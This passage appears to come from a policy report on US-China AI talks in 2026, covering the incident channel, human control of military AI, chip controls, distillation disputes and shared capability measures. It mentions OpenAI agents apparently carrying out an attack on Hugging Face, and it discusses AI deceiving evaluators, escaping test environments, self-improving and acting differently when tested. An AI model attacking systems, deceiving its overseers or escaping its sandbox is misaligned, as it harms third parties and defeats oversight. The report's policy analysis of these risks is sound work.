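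Companies can also write one document for the law and follow another. Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He thinks a determined company could probably game any risk report that lawmakers specified. An auditor with access to internal records would make gaming the report harder, if the law let the auditor examine the company's practices as well as the document it filed.

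Annual audits would also be slow. A rival relying on them could learn of a breach a year after it happened. At the recent pace, the frontier would advance about 15 ECI points between December 2026 and the start of 2028, and another 14 between one yearly audit and the next.

A federal law could set one format for the whole country. Amodei wants it to be a minimum that states can exceed. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, the Democratic majority in the new Congress may improve the chances of such a law, but Trump could veto it.

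## What the United States and China have agreed, and what holds them back

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. Neither has accepted a limit on how capable its systems may become or how fast they may improve. The talks still matter for a shared measure, because the two governments have to agree on what an incident is before they can report one to each other.

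### From Beijing to Washington

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on it, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

Over the summer, each side explained the coming talks in terms of the race. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. In Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the administration's dealings with China, had named a Chinese lead as the biggest AI risk to America (Seth, 2026).

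After meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* notes that he did not explain how the system would work.

Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later made both ideas official. A single item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commits the governments to exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, meeting again in November and establishing "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, contains the same commitments.

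The two versions use different names for the technology. In the American version, the leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, and set up an SI Dialogue; in the Chinese version, they set up an AI Dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems far beyond human ability. The mismatch does little harm in a conversation, but if an agreement limited "super intelligence", the parties could disagree about whether it covered any existing system.

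### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the dialogue more fully in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the countries. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

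Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes it as a plan for the whole relationship.

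The most specific result came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC in an interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the military understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work.

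The governments seem to have made little progress on the incident channel. They had agreed in September to establish one, but the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle to explore one, with its scope and operation still unclear.

### How close this comes to a shared measure

| Subject | Who has announced it | What remains open |
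|---|---|---|
| AI Dialogue | Both governments, in writing | Its agenda and how often it meets |
| Incident channel | Both governments, in writing | What counts as an incident, who reports it and how soon |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, as something he expects | Which tests, and whether either side shares results |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | What counts as "major" and as human involvement |
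| Limit on capability or pace | Nobody | Everything |

None of this is a shared measure yet. The exchange of testing practices comes closest, since two governments that tested models the same way could at least understand each other's results. But Bessent spoke only of practices, and a country can explain how it tests for hacking ability without revealing how well its best model did.

The incident channel could also produce a shared measure of AI incidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the channel would need designated contacts, emergency procedures and a protocol for classifying incidents. Nuclear regulators have used such a classification since 1990, on an international scale that runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident such as Chernobyl. An AI equivalent would record harm and near misses rather than capability, but both governments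 would have to accept its definitions.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows why the definitions would have to specify when a reporting deadline starts. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI says it realised only on 20 July that they were probably responsible. If each government had to report a serious incident within 24 hours of its start, the United States would have missed the deadline by about a week without knowing it. If the 24 hours began when the company found out, a government could meet the deadline only if the company told it at once. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, points out that the plan so far does not involve the private sector.

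He also doubts that the two countries would use the channel well. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun is more hopeful, because a warning system requires only that the two sides recognise a shared vulnerability, which they can do without trusting each other.

### Dangers that both sides already recognise

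The two governments could agree on definitions more easily if they feared the same dangers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, the latest version of its government-backed guidance on AI risks, lists three that also worry American developers: AI that improves itself, AI that deceives its evaluators and AI that escapes from test environments.

The US government's list has been narrower than China's. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 concentrated on cyberattacks and on help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The closest American equivalents to the Chinese list come mostly from companies and California. OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for AI that speeds up its own development, and California's SB 53 covers some kinds of deception.

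Even where American and Chinese rules both cover deception by AI models, they can define it differently. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but such deception could count under a Chinese standard written to catch models that fool their evaluators. Regulators in the two places could therefore report different numbers of incidents for the same model.

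Self-improvement is even harder to define, because every leading developer already uses AI to help build AI. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule would allow Claude's current role at Anthropic, where by the company's estimate it leads 26% of AI research under human supervision. It would also allow Claude to lead 90%, provided people still approved and helped with the work. The rule therefore forbids self-improvement without human involvement but doesn't limit the speed of self-improvement, which rivals need to measure if they want to pace development.

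Escapes from test environments are probably the best thing to measure first. The two governments could define an escape as an AI system running code or sending data on any computer that its testers had not approved. Investigators could use computer logs to check whether an escape had occurred, and neither country would have to reveal how capable its systems were. The number of escapes found would still depend on how hard each country looked for them.

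### What researchers have proposed

In their dialogues, scientists have gone further than the governments. The Beijing statement also proposed red lines against AI systems seeking power, helping to build weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving regulators. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the group called for red lines that countries could verify, and for an international body through which safety authorities would share information about risks and standardise their evaluation methods.

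That body could be well suited to maintain a shared measure. The statements show that experts from both countries can agree on a text. But the statements are not binding, and scientists who attend such meetings may be more worried about AI than the officials who would have to sign a treaty. Agreeing on which test decides whether a model has crossed a line would also be much harder.

Ten days before Bessent met He, the Center for American Progress, a think tank with close ties to the Democratic Party, made a more modest request in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank asked the governments to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns and to share AI research. The definitions would come first, and any slowdown would come later, if at all. This order makes sense because a promise to slow down in response to an urgent danger means little until both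 sides know what would qualify.

Speakers at a Brookings Institution discussion on 6 October suggested starting even smaller. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which each side would first share limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and add more over time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either country to restraint. His two examples were testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test and building test environments that AI systems cannot escape. Framework 3.0 covers both problems.

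James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), his reasons were that the two sides see the risks differently and that negotiators lack the data they would need. He preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines.

Lewis's objection is partly a reason to work on measurement now. The test-ban negotiators also lacked data, and the Soviet Union and the United States obtained some by measuring each other's explosions. The United States and China could obtain some on a small scale through selective sharing, for example by analysing the same public incident and comparing their conclusions. Selective sharing could not supply the most important data, which is about unreleased models, and better data would not make the two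 governments equally worried.

### Joint testing without China

Some governments already test AI models together. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union launched an international network of government AI safety institutes that did not include China.

For the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on several languages and on whether it made up facts that were missing from a text it was given. They found that small differences in method could change the results. As allies, they had no reason to suspect one another of cheating. If the same discrepancy had appeared between the United States and China over a model near an agreed limit, each might have accused the other of bad faith.

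A second exercise compared models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, and a third tested AI agents. The network has therefore worked on problems that an agreement with China would raise, but China, whose agreement matters most, has not taken part. A Chinese developer has little reason to accept a method that its government had no part in designing.

The China AI Safety and Development Association could be a partner for such work. Several leading Chinese research institutions launched it in February 2025 and presented it as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. It could repeat one of the network's published exercises on the same open model and compare results, without China having to join the network or anyone having to share secrets.

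### Chip controls and the fear of being held behind

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. American rules already limited direct sales, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Washington argues that advanced chips could strengthen China's armed forces and its AI. Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November.

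The Treasury Department, which Bessent heads, wrote the new rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The official responsible for cooperation with China on AI safety therefore also helped restrict China's AI industry. Bessent sees no contradiction because he thinks American developers have to stay ahead to defend the country against attacks that use Chinese models.

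China could easily see a request to slow down as another way of keeping it behind, and it has objected to measures that could limit its ability to catch up. In *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Los Angeles Times supplement paid for by the Chinese side, Foreign Minister Wang Yi defined fairness between the countries as, among other things, neither side seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". A halt that froze both countries where they stood would not meet this standard. A fixed capability ceiling would let China catch up, but Washington regards that outcome as the main danger. Even Amodei, who wants a slowdown, wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger".

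Chip controls also make it harder for inspectors to get the full count of existing chips they would need. Suppose China holds 50,000 smuggled chips. If it declares them, American officials can trace the serial numbers and close the smuggling routes, so China may prefer not to declare them. The United States could promise not to use the declaration for enforcement, but China would have to believe that promise while the United States kept adding restrictions.

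The governments have not agreed on a figure for the American lead. Trump said in November that the United States was leading "by a lot". Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year.

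These claims may all be defensible, because they describe different things and because a gap in benchmark scores depends heavily on the benchmark. Two models with ECI scores of 170 and 160 are about eight and a half months apart at the recent pace. By the ECI's formula, with a steepness of 0.2, they would score 99.8% and 98.2% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140, and 73% and 27% on one with a difficulty of 165. An official could choose the first benchmark to show that China had nearly caught up, or the second to show a comfortable lead. An agreed method would remove that choice, though it might also reveal a gap narrow enough to make both sides hurry.

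### Accusations of copying

On 8 September, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of running "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The method, called distillation, is to ask a strong model large numbers of questions and train a weaker one on its answers. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

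The dispute affects measurement because a thorough test of a model can look much like distillation. If Chinese evaluators asked an American model 20,000 difficult questions, they would get 20,000 answers that a Chinese company could use for training. An American company would have good reason to refuse, or to allow so few questions that the result was imprecise. Confidential testing could keep the answers from the evaluators, but only on equipment that both countries trusted.

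The more Chinese developers learn from American models, the less the United States would risk by pausing alone. But the two governments publicly disagree about whether this copying happens, so they are unlikely to agree on how much it helps Chinese developers.

### Washington's opposition to global rules

A shared measure needs someone to maintain it. An international body is the obvious candidate, but Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

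His administration had taken a similar position on testing. In June 2025 it renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre still tests models for dangerous abilities, so it could take part in joint measurement, but whether it may accept a common standard is a political decision.

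Trump has left some room for an agreement. After the Shenzhen meeting he told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. A bilateral arrangement would fit his position better than a global one. It would also be easier to negotiate, but it would not bind other countries, and developers could move to them.

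American policy could also change. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Congress could impose a pause without China's agreement, but supporters of a pause would soon face questions about what China was doing in the meantime.

### Military secrecy

The understanding on military AI is the only one so far that concerns conduct rather than communication, and it would be among the hardest to check. Suppose an AI system recommends 100 targets an hour and an officer approves every one. A human is involved in each decision, but has an average of only 36 seconds to make it. An inspector would have to watch the system in use to find out whether the officer exercises any judgement, and would also see how quickly the inspected country's forces could fight. Arms inspectors have often faced this trade-off between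 transparency and security.

Both militaries have reasons to want speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has tried to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He supports the understanding but wants clear rules on which decisions humans must make, because commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. In September, Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's use of AI and drones.

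Military secrecy also makes it harder to share measures of civilian AI, because the same model can write software for a bank and plan an attack on a power grid. A government that reveals its best system's score on a hacking test also reveals something about its weapons. But if each country excluded military systems from a capability limit, a developer could move a forbidden project into a military programme, where foreign evaluators could not inspect it.

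### What could happen at the Miami summit

Trump and Xi are likely to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. At Brookings in October, Chan and Sheehan hoped the November talks would produce a regular, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible. Neither was clearly in place after Shenzhen, so both could be discussed in Miami.

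The leaders will have to split their attention between AI and trade. The truce in their trade dispute lasts until 10 January 2027, and Beijing wants to stop further chip controls. In the Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Chinese officials needed to "negotiate night and day" before the summit. She advised them not to retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, which would wreck the truce.

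Bessent handles both trade and AI for the United States, which could help the two sides exchange a concession on one for progress on the other, but could also let a quarrel over chips or minerals stall the AI talks. Sun argues that summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. For AI, such an institution could begin as a small group of technical staff from both countries with authority to decide how serious an incident was.
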